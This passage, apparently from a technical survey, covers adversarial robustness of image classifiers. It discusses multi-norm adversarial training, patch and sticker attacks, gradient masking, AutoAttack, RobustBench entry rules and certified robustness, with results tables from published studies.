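Wu and colleagues doubled the perturbation limit ε in stages, training at 4/255, then 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, each time starting from the previous network. On faces, training directly at 16/255 had failed, but staged training reached 90.6% clean accuracy at 16/255 and 80.9% at 32/255. On road signs, the last stage lowered clean accuracy from 97.0% to 65.6%, so a gradual schedule does not always work.

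Large limits also make it easy to overestimate robustness. Shaeiri and colleagues trained an MNIST network up to ε = 0.5, and it appeared to have 80% accuracy under the PGD attack used in training. Its true robust accuracy can't be that high, because an attacker with that limit can turn every digit uniformly grey. PGD with 1,000 shorter steps reduced the figure to 30%, and 2,000 steps using the gradient instead of its sign reduced it to between 14% and 20%. The same attacks hardly affected the network trained up to 0.4.

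Beyond some limit, no method of training can help, because the classes themselves overlap under attack. Shaeiri and colleagues worked this out for a simple case. Suppose the images of two equally common classes scatter around two centres a distance D apart, with standard deviation σ in every direction. Under a mild assumption about the boundary, the lowest possible error against L2 attacks of size ε is

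Φ((2ε − D) / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If D = 4σ, the lowest error is 2.3% without an attack and 15.9% at ε = σ. At ε = 2σ, half the distance between the centres, it is 50%, which is no better than a coin toss.

### Robustness to a norm not used in training

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, tested the library's ResNet-50s under norms other than the one used in training, including L1, the sum of the absolute changes. Their L1 limit of 12 on CIFAR-10 lets the attacker turn 12 of an image's 3,072 values from black to white, or make smaller changes to more of them. They used AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, so some of their figures are lower than MadryLab's.

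| Dataset | Training | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity 8/255 | 50.9% | 59.4% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 0.5 | 29.7% | 70.3% | 27.0% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity 4/255 | 29.8% | 17.7% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | L2 3.0 | 25.0% | 40.5% | 14.0% |

The test limits for CIFAR-10 are 8/255, 0.5 and 12. For ImageNet they are 4/255, 2.0 and 255.

Each network has some robustness to the other norm of the pair L2 and L-infinity, but the L-infinity networks have almost none to L1. A linear score shows why. Suppose the correct class leads by m, and the attacker wants to erase this lead. The smallest change that does so has size

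- m / ‖w‖₁ in L-infinity,
- m / ‖w‖₂ in L2,
- m / max|wᵢ| in L1, because the cheapest L1 attack puts the whole change on the value with the largest weight.

A linear classifier with 3,071 weights of 1 and one weight of 100 can have a lead just large enough to withstand an L-infinity change of 8/255. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, it then also withstands L2 changes of up to 0.87, more than the usual limit of 0.5. But an L1 change of about 1 defeats it, and the attacker only has to change the input with the large weight. That weight makes up only 3% of ‖w‖₁, so L-infinity training hardly penalises it. It contributes much more to ‖w‖₂, so L2 training does more to reduce it.

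The relative size of the balls helps explain how the L2 network performs under L-infinity attacks. With the limits given earlier, changing every pixel value by the full L-infinity limit gives a change whose L2 norm is 3.5 times the L2 training limit on CIFAR-10, but only twice that limit on ImageNet. Under L-infinity attacks, the L2 network trails the L-infinity network by 21 points on CIFAR-10 and by only 5 points on ImageNet.

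Cross-norm robustness depends on the architecture, or on the training recipe that goes with it, as well as on the geometry of the norm balls. Croce and Hein also tested two ImageNet networks, a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-S, both trained at L-infinity 4/255 in the same earlier study. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates every patch to all the others. The two networks had almost the same L-infinity accuracy, 36.7% for the ResNet-50 and 35.6% for the DeiT-S, but their L2 accuracy was 15.6% and 40.1%, respectively.

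*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, October 2026) tested whether L1 attacks need large changes to single values by keeping the L1 limit and also capping the change to each value. Against networks with standard training, a cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's success in all 18 settings. Against two L-infinity-trained transformers, the stronger of the two attacks tested lost more than 5% of its success under every cap, even one of 64/255. This supports the account above, since a cap brings the attack closer to the ball these networks were trained on. The results for the weaker attack were less clear, and on ImageNet it kept its full success with a cap of 4/255.

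### Training against several norms at once

An attacker may choose any norm, so researchers measure union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under the attacks in every norm considered. Union accuracy cannot exceed the network's lowest accuracy for a single norm. The library's L-infinity network for CIFAR-10 has a union accuracy of 5.0%, and its L2 network has 23.0%.

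Tramèr and Boneh proposed two training strategies in 2019, both of which run separate L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks on every image. The maximum strategy directly targets the worst case by training on whichever of the three attacked versions has the highest loss. The average strategy trains on all three, so no attack goes unused. Both take about three times as long as training against one norm.

Maini, Wong and Kolter combined the three norms inside the attack. At each PGD step, their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), computes one gradient, tries the best step for each norm, and keeps the one that raises the loss most. A single attack can therefore mix all three kinds of change. Training with MSD takes only about twice as long as ordinary adversarial training because the three trial steps share one gradient calculation.

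Croce and Hein argued that the L2 attack is unnecessary if the L1 and L-infinity limits are large enough. Because a linear classifier has a flat boundary, one that classifies every point in the L1 and L-infinity balls correctly also does so for every point on a straight line between them, and therefore for their whole convex hull. With the CIFAR-10 limits, the largest L2 ball that fits inside the union of the two balls has a radius of about 0.22, but the largest that fits inside their convex hull has a radius of about 0.6 (roughly the square root of the product of the two limits), which is enough to cover the L2 limit of 0.5.

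Neural networks are not linear, so the idea was tested by training networks with several pairs of limits that had the same product. Across these pairs, the radius for the union ranged from 0.13 to 0.44, but the radius for the convex hull barely changed. The resulting networks had similar L2 robustness, as expected from the convex hull.

Extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT) uses only one attack per batch, either L1 or L-infinity. It chooses each norm in proportion to the network's recent error under that norm. If the error is 60% under L1 and 40% under L-infinity, 60% of the batches get an L1 attack.

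Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18 from random weights with each method on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| L2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| L1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| Average | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| Maximum | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
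| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |

The maximum strategy's L-infinity accuracy is only 2.4 points lower than that of L-infinity training, and its union accuracy is almost 38 points higher. E-AT's union accuracy is within 1.6 points of the maximum strategy's, with about a third of the training computation. Ranking by mean accuracy over the three norms changes the order, putting E-AT first and the average strategy ahead of both the maximum strategy and MSD.

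Fine-tuning can make a network trained against one norm robust to several, without training from scratch. Three epochs of E-AT raised the union accuracy of the library's L-infinity ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 from 5.0% to 43.4% and lowered its L-infinity accuracy by 4.9 points. A WideResNet-70-16 trained with extra data reached the highest union accuracy, rising from 8.1% to 51.2%. On ImageNet, one epoch raised union accuracy from 0.0% to 21.7% for the library's L-infinity network and from 13.5% to 23.1% for its L2 network.

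Fine-tuning can also adapt a network trained for one norm to another. After one epoch of L-infinity training, the library's L2 network for ImageNet had 31.5% accuracy at 4/255, slightly above the 29.8% of the network trained for L-infinity from the start. Its L2 accuracy stayed at 40.1%, compared with 17.7% for the L-infinity network. At least for this architecture, L2 training followed by a little L-infinity training gave better robustness to both attacks, but clean accuracy was about 4 points lower.

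Progress since then has been modest. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, added a penalty on correlations between a network's weights to *RAMP* (2024), a method by Jiang and Singh that aligns the network's outputs under attacks in different norms. These are the union accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an L1 limit of 12 in both columns:

| Method | L-infinity 2/255, L2 0.5 | L-infinity 8/255, L2 1.5 |
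|---|---|---|
| E-AT | 55.4% | 25.5% |
| Tramèr and Boneh | 56.4% | 35.6% |
| RAMP | 59.1% | 37.1% |
| RAMP with S2O | 59.9% | 37.5% |

Neither column is comparable with the earlier table, because the limits differ. The last column is also unfair to E-AT, since its L2 limit of 1.5 is far above the limit of about 0.6 for which Croce and Hein proposed E-AT. The penalty adds only 0.8 and 0.4 points. When Croce and Hein repeated their fine-tuning with five random seeds, union accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.8 points, so gains of this size could be due to chance.

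*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a system that achieves a larger gain by sending each image to a mixture of specialised networks. Its union accuracy was 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for MSD, and 39.65% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 35.84% for MSD. Part of this gain may come simply from the capacity that the extra networks add.

### Stickers, patches and eyeglass frames

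Many attacks in the physical world fall outside all of these balls because attackers change a small area as much as they need to. Printed eyeglass frames that cover 6.5% of a 224-by-224 photograph affect about 9,800 values. If each value changes by 0.5, the L2 size of the change is about 49, roughly sixteen times the usual ImageNet limit.

Wu and colleagues tested whether robustness to small changes carries over to such attacks. For L-infinity, they used PGD training, including the staged version described above. For L2, they used randomised smoothing rather than adversarial training. Smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the most common answer. They drew the frames and stickers onto digital images, so the attacker did not have to handle printing, lighting or viewing angle.

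In the first test, an attacker optimised the colours of eyeglass frames to make a face-recognition network misidentify ten people. The best L-infinity network was less than 70% accurate on unaltered images and less than 40% accurate under strong attacks. Randomised smoothing was less than 20% accurate even under fairly weak attacks.

The second test used stickers on 40 images of stop signs. The table shows the share that each network still recognised, using the best settings for each defence:

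| Defence | No attack | 10 attack steps | 1,000 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 42.5% | 25% |
| L-infinity training, staged to 16/255 | 97.5% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 100% | 70% | 62.5% |
| Training on occluded images | 100% | 92% | 90.5% |

Here smoothing did better than L-infinity training, the reverse of the result on faces. There were only 40 images, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points, but the gap to the last row is too large to be due to chance.

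The L-infinity and smoothing defences worked against the attacks they were designed for. On faces, the staged network trained up to 16/255 kept 73.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, and smoothing with its strongest noise kept 83.0% at an L2 limit of 3.0. Their poor results on frames and stickers therefore come mainly from the mismatch between those attacks and the ones they were designed for, rather than from a failure to train.

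The defence in the last row is adversarial training with a different attack. The attack slides a grey rectangle across the image to find the position that raises the loss most, then runs PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle with a very large limit. The rectangles covered about 5% of each road sign. This training protected against the sticker shapes without ever using them. It lowered clean accuracy on all road signs from 98.7% to 92.5%. A faster way of placing the rectangle gave 95.8% clean accuracy and 84% accuracy on the attacked stop signs.

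Training against small changes can make a network more vulnerable to a patch. On faces, with a patch covering 5% of the image, accuracy was 80.7% for the undefended network, 62.0% for the smoothed network and 48.3% for the network trained against L-infinity attacks. A network trained with rectangles covering 10% of the image had 98.7% accuracy against a patch of that size. Its accuracy was 97.2% when the patch covered 15% of the image, but 24.2% at 25%.

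Training against several norms gives some protection against patch attacks, even when the training includes no patches. In Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, accuracy under a patch attack was 21.6% after L-infinity training, 25.0% after L2 training and 37.7% after E-AT, which trains against several norms. The L-infinity network classified 2.0% of images correctly under all of eight unfamiliar attacks, including patches, artificial fog and altered borders, compared with 4.5% for the L2 network and 15.9% for the E-AT network.

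## Measuring and reporting robustness

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so a weak attack can overstate a network's robustness. Suppose a network correctly classifies 40 of 100 images under every allowed change. An attack that finds adversarial examples for only 45 of the other 60 gives a measured robust accuracy of 55% instead of the true 40%.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that breaking a defence, which takes only one working attack, is easier than showing that no attack works. Comparisons between papers are also unreliable, since the defence with the highest reported accuracy may simply have been tested against the weakest attack.

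### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes the gradients useless to an attacker but leaves the adversarial examples where they were. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the design of the defence itself causes the masking, and they describe three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. If a defence rounds every pixel value, for example, a tiny change to the image usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.
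- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run, because the defence randomly alters the image or the network. A single gradient may point in a poor direction.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the defence passes the image through a very long computation, such as an optimisation loop, before classifying it.

Athalye and colleagues developed or adapted a way around each kind of obfuscated gradient. To attack a defence that shatters gradients, the attacker runs it as usual to get its output, but replaces the part that shatters the gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For example, if the defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth, the rounded image is close to the original, so the attacker can compute the gradient at the rounded image and apply it to the original. The attack still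 works, though the direction is slightly wrong and it may need more steps.

If a defense is randomized, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). If a defense runs the image through a long loop, the attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and the loop leaves its outputs unchanged. The attacker can then search over z without differentiating through the loop.

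Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Under the original papers' threat models, new attacks reduced six of these to 9% accuracy or less and the seventh to 55%. The other two defences used adversarial training, and one of them, PGD training, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.031.

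They also list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling inside the ball finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger ε does not make the attack succeed more often.

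None of these should happen if the gradient attack works properly. A white-box attacker, for example, can always use a black-box method.

A network that shows none of the signs may still have masked gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that inject random noise into the network. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might not cover every case.

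### An MNIST network that PGD misjudged

The MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues, trained at an L-infinity limit of 0.3, is a clear case of gradient masking. It seemed to withstand large L2 changes until researchers tried attacks that do not use gradients. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, found that L2 changes as small as those that fool undefended networks could also fool this one.

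Schott and colleagues used several decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted label and so are unaffected by zero gradients. For L2, the Boundary Attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. They also introduced the Pointwise Attack, which tries to change as few pixels as possible. It adds random black and white pixels until the network makes a mistake, then restores each changed pixel if the image stays misclassified.

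Schott and colleagues also found that, under L-infinity attacks, the network did not do much better than one that turns each pixel black or white before classifying the digit. Adding 0.3 to a black pixel gives 0.3, which rounds back to 0. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so an L-infinity attacker limited to changes of 0.3 can flip almost none of them. An L2 attacker can concentrate the change on fewer pixels. Flipping one black pixel takes a change of just over 0.5, so flipping k of them takes an L2 change of just over 0.5√k. The network had seemed accurate under L2 changes of up to 4.5, which is enough to flip 80 of a digit's 784 pixels.

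### The four attacks in AutoAttack

A careful tester would try several losses, step sizes and attacks, including some that don't use gradients, but the result would depend on the tester's skill. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, noted that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines had misjudged their defences. To address this, they proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with the same settings on every network.

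Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole ball, and checks its progress at fixed points. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
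- The step size did not change at the last check, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

If only 16 of the first 22 steps raised the loss, for example, the step size drops from 2ε to ε. After each cut, APGD restarts from the best image found so far. The attack therefore explores widely at first and then searches more finely around its best result. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one, which steadies the path while the steps are long.

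One of the two versions of APGD uses cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can round to zero when the network is very confident. A network can become more confident without becoming more robust. For example, multiplying every score by 100 pushes the probability of the top class towards 1 but leaves all the predictions unchanged. Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 network from the 2019 paper *Controlling Neural Level Sets*. Almost every entry of the loss gradient with respect to the image was zero, so PGD with cross-entropy hardly worked. Dividing the scores by a constant made the same attack much more effective.

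The Carlini-Wagner margin loss is less prone to this problem, but it still depends on the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, where "logits" means the raw scores:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5. Adding the same number to every score also leaves the loss unchanged. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the network classifies the image correctly, and is positive only when it misclassifies the image.

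AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss:

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2), where z_t is the score of the target class.

The denominator includes the fourth-highest score because otherwise the loss would stay at −1 whenever the correct class ranked first and the target third. APGD runs 100 steps against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10 but only 9 of 999 on ImageNet.

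Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained against L-infinity attacks. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. Average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the PGD version that was most often strongest, 54.00% under APGD with cross-entropy, and 48.53% under APGD with the DLR loss. Changing the loss therefore lowered robust accuracy much more than changing the step-size rule did.

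The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), searches for the smallest change that causes an error. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat near the current image and uses this approximation to compute its next step. The attack succeeds if the change it finds is no larger than ε. FAB uses gradients of the scores, but it has worked on some networks with masked gradients.

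The fourth attack, Square Attack, uses only the network's scores. It tries random square-shaped changes to the image and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error, using up to 5,000 queries per image.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Suppose one attack fools a network on images 1 to 5 out of ten, and another on images 4 to 7. Accuracy is 50% under the first attack and 60% under the second, but 30% under the two together. To save time, AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images that the earlier attacks failed on.

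### Re-testing published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers, 43 trained against L-infinity attacks and 6 against L2. In all but one case, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8 of those. In the exception, their figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from a 200-step PGD attack with 180 restarts. They also tested nine randomised cases with an adapted version of AutoAttack. Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine, and by more than 10 points in seven.

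The table shows six of the deterministic networks. The first five are for CIFAR-10, at 8/255 or 0.031. "Level sets" is the network with very large scores described above. "Bilateral" is from a 2019 paper on fast adversarial training, and "k-winners" keeps only the strongest activations in each layer.

| Network | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
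| PGD training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% |
| Level sets | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Bilateral | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| k-winners | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| PGD training, MNIST | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

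Each attack in the table looks weak on at least one network. The cross-entropy attack nearly fails on the level-set network, whose clean accuracy is 81.30%. FAB fails completely on the k-winners network, whose output jumps as the image changes. Square Attack succeeds on most images there because it does not need gradients, and it is also the strongest attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks in the study. APGD with the DLR loss is the most reliable single attack, never more than 12 points behind the best of the four.

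Averaging the four results would hide these failures. For the bilateral network the average is 48.8%, although the attacks together leave only 26.93%.

PGD training and TRADES each lost about 3 points, while several newer defences that claimed higher robustness fell well below both. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, but do not claim it finds every weakness.

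### RobustBench's entry conditions

RobustBench applies this test to networks that researchers submit. Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that standard attacks can test reliably, which leads to three technical conditions:

- The network must generally have nonzero gradients with respect to the image. Otherwise gradient attacks have nothing to follow, and attacks without gradients tend to be weaker. BPDA can help, but someone has to choose a suitable approximation for each defence.
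- The same image must always produce the same output. Randomness makes standard attacks less effective, and if predictions vary between runs, robust accuracy itself needs a different definition.
- The network must not run an optimisation loop while classifying an image. Computing gradients through the loop is difficult or very expensive, so such defences usually need attacks with specially designed losses.

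For a network to be listed on RobustBench, a publicly available paper must describe its method. The developers must also share the weights, though not necessarily with the public, so that the team can run AutoAttack itself. The team may temporarily list a network without its weights, but it marks the result as unverified.

These conditions exclude some defences that may be robust. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the leaderboard and say they will relax the conditions if reliable standard tests for such defences appear.

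AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a network that meets all three conditions. It did so for the k-winners network, whose low accuracy under Square Attack was a sign that the gradient attacks had missed adversarial examples. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack brings accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient attacks reached. The leaderboard flags such entries and also lists any lower accuracy another attack has achieved.

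The late-2020 leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* shows the value of a common test. These are its last five entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Method | Published as | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold regularisation | Preprint, 2020 | 90.84% | 1.35% |
| Restricting the hidden space | ICCV 2019 | 89.16% | 0.28% |
| Jacobian adversarial regularisation | ICLR 2020 | 93.79% | 0.26% |
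| ClusTR | Preprint, 2020 | 91.03% | 0.00% |
| Standard training | – | 94.78% | 0.00% |

All four defences are almost as vulnerable as the undefended network in the last row. The two conference papers had reported robust accuracies of 32.32% and 15.5%. Almost none of this robustness was real, but readers could not have known that from the published figures alone.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. By 2020, most researchers expected authors to try such attacks on their own defences, but many authors did so poorly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the researchers who proposed them had all attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the team concluded that nobody can automate the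 design of adaptive attacks.

When standard attacks fail on a defence, the tester has to find out why and adapt the attack. BPDA, extra restarts of Square Attack, and averaging over random draws were all developed this way. A tester should go beyond AutoAttack if the defence violates one of RobustBench's conditions, if AutoAttack issues a warning, or if any of the five signs of masking appears.

AutoAttack has a "rand" version for randomised defences. It runs only APGD, with the cross-entropy and DLR losses, and averages the gradient over several random draws at each step. It omits FAB because FAB produces images so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can undo the misclassification. The rand version is a narrower test than the standard one, so their scores are not directly comparable.

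Averaging alone may not be enough. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes 2025 work by Kassis and colleagues on diffusion purification, a defence that uses an image-generating model to clean each image before classification. The defence's robustness collapsed once the attacker computed the gradients correctly and took enough random samples. *AUTO-ART* also cites a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that TRADES, an adversarial training method, can mask gradients at some combinations of batch size, learning rate and β, so adversarially trained models need these checks too.

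### Testing two claims from 2026

In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), Habibi, Ziu and colleagues claim high robustness for a network that never trains on adversarial images. Its units behave like coupled oscillators, and it first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 86.81% on clean images and 76.63% under the rand version of AutoAttack at 8/255, with 20 draws per gradient.

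Some of the checks gave the expected results. Accuracy fell steadily from 79.80% with ten PGD steps to 76.10% with 100, and these gradient attacks were stronger than the black-box Square Attack, which left accuracy at 81.81%. But PGD images computed on a separate ResNet-50 reduced accuracy to 70.59%, and a transfer attack that outperforms white-box attacks is one of the five warning signs. A white-box attacker could have used those same images, so the white-box attacks must have missed many adversarial examples. The network's true robust accuracy is at most 70.59%, and Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger adaptive attacks might lower this bound.

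A better test would combine all these attacks image by image, then run PGD from the transferred images using the network's own gradients. Habibi and colleagues also trained a version without randomness, which reached 76.81% under the rand protocol. The full AutoAttack is the obvious test for that version because it adds FAB and Square Attack, but they do not report that result.

Other recent proposals keep adversarial training and add a module that alters the network's activations at inference. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, tested their module, A3, and several earlier ones with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. CAS and CIFS are earlier modules that suppress selected channels:

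| Network | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.04% | 47.51% | 48.19% | 44.28% |
| With CAS | 82.45% | 48.93% | 50.20% | 43.40% |
| With CIFS | 80.62% | 49.45% | 49.06% | 43.65% |
| With A3 | 84.37% | 57.01% | 52.33% | 47.28% |

A3 raises accuracy by 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. The gain is 4.1 points under the Carlini-Wagner attack, so much of the advantage under PGD probably comes from PGD's cross-entropy loss. CAS and CIFS improve accuracy under PGD but reduce it slightly under AutoAttack, so they would have ranked above plain training if tested only with PGD.

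The remaining 3 points for A3 could be real, but an adaptive attack should target the module itself. A3 uses a learned mask to set how strongly it rescales each channel, and the mask's formula includes random noise. A tester should check whether the noise stays on at inference and, if so, average the gradients over it. Another useful test would replace the mask with a fixed one while computing gradients, as in BPDA.

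### Certified and empirical robustness

The measures described so far are of empirical robustness, which is accuracy under the attacks tried so far. Certified robustness is the share of images for which a proof rules out every adversarial example within the limit, so it gives a lower bound on true robust accuracy. Randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of an image described earlier, is the best-known way to certify L2 robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that if the noise has standard deviation σ and the network gives the top class with probability p > 0.5, no L2 change smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, this radius is 0.32. Because p is estimated from samples, the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. Certified accuracy is often well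 below accuracy under attack, especially if the training did not aim for a certificate, but the two can be close. For one MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested, a deterministic method certified 93.32% at an L-infinity limit of 0.3, and AutoAttack left 93.96%, so the true figure lies between them. A certificate doesn't cover changes outside its limit. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which makes changes that exceed the certified limit but are hard to see, and obtains a certificate for the wrong answer.

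### What to report

Carlini and colleagues call the items on their own evaluation checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient", since every defence needs separate thought. But a robust accuracy is hard to interpret without the following details:

- The norm, ε and the units. Athalye and colleagues, for example, normalise L2 distance by the number of pixels, so their limit of 0.005 is on a different scale from the customary 0.5.
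- The attack. For AutoAttack, this means the version, and for PGD, the loss, number of steps, step size and restarts.
- The test images. Croce and Hein used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points at 28% accuracy. The *robustness* library's L2 network had 55.3% clean accuracy on them, whereas MadryLab reports 57.90%.
- Any extra training data. RobustBench marks entries that use it, because it gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy.
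- The checkpoint. Robust overfitting can put the best and final checkpoints 8 points apart on CIFAR-10, so a paper should say which one it tested and which images it used to choose it.

Results at several values of ε are also useful because the ranking of defences can depend on the limit chosen. Schott and colleagues compared the PGD-trained MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues with their own network, which classifies a digit by checking how well a separate model of each class can reproduce it. The PGD-trained network did better at an L-infinity limit of 0.3, but Schott and colleagues' network did better at 0.35. Testing a range of limits also shows whether accuracy eventually falls to zero, as it should.

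Releasing the code and weights makes independent tests much easier. Carlini and colleagues note that rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences took Athalye and colleagues five times as long as testing them.

Rounding ε even slightly can affect a ranking. The usual limit of 8/255 is about 0.0314, but some papers use 0.031, which is about 7.9/255. Athalye and colleagues equate 0.031 with 8/256, which is 0.03125. The *robustness* library's L-infinity network for CIFAR-10 loses a little over 4 points of accuracy for each 1/255 added to the limit, so using 0.031 instead of 8/255 would raise its measured accuracy by about 0.4 points.

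On the late-2020 leaderboard, RobustBench marked six entries as using a perturbation limit of 0.031 instead of 8/255, which is slightly larger. One of the six ranked 15th with 53.57% robust accuracy, just ahead of two networks tested at 8/255, which had 53.51% and 53.42%. The smaller limit alone could explain that order. The difference between the limits grows if the attacker has to save the result as an ordinary image file, where pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, because 8/255 then lets each value change by up to eight and 0.031 by only seven.

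## How robust accuracy was raised, and where it levels off

On CIFAR-10 at L-infinity 8/255, the PGD-trained network from 2017 has 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the network trained with TRADES has 53.08%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of the RobustBench leaderboard, reports 75.28% for the best network listed in July 2026. Much of the gain came from training on far more images than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set, at first photographs from the web and later images from generative models. Larger networks and better-tuned training added most of the rest.

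### Why robust learning needs more images

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues showed that a robust classifier can need many more training images than an ordinary one. They studied two classes whose images scatter around opposite centres, θ and −θ. Suppose that each of the d entries of θ is 1 or −1, and that each image is its class's centre plus random noise with standard deviation σ in every entry. Given m labelled images, a learner can flip the sign of those from the second class, average all m, and use the average as the weights w of a linear classifier.

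Each weight is then the correct value plus some noise. The noise from different entries mostly cancels in the score w·x, but it adds up in ‖w‖₁, which is a sum of absolute values. An L-infinity attack lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, so the learner needs enough images to average the noise away.

With d = 1,000,000, σ = 16 and ε = 0.5, a classifier whose weights come from a single image gives the correct class an average score of 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 257,000. It therefore misclassifies about one clean image in 20,000. An attack lowers the score by about 6.4 million and succeeds every time. If the weights come from 100 images, an attack lowers the score by only 760,000, leaving an average of about 240,000. The standard deviation is now about 30,000, an eighth of that average, so attacks almost never succeed.

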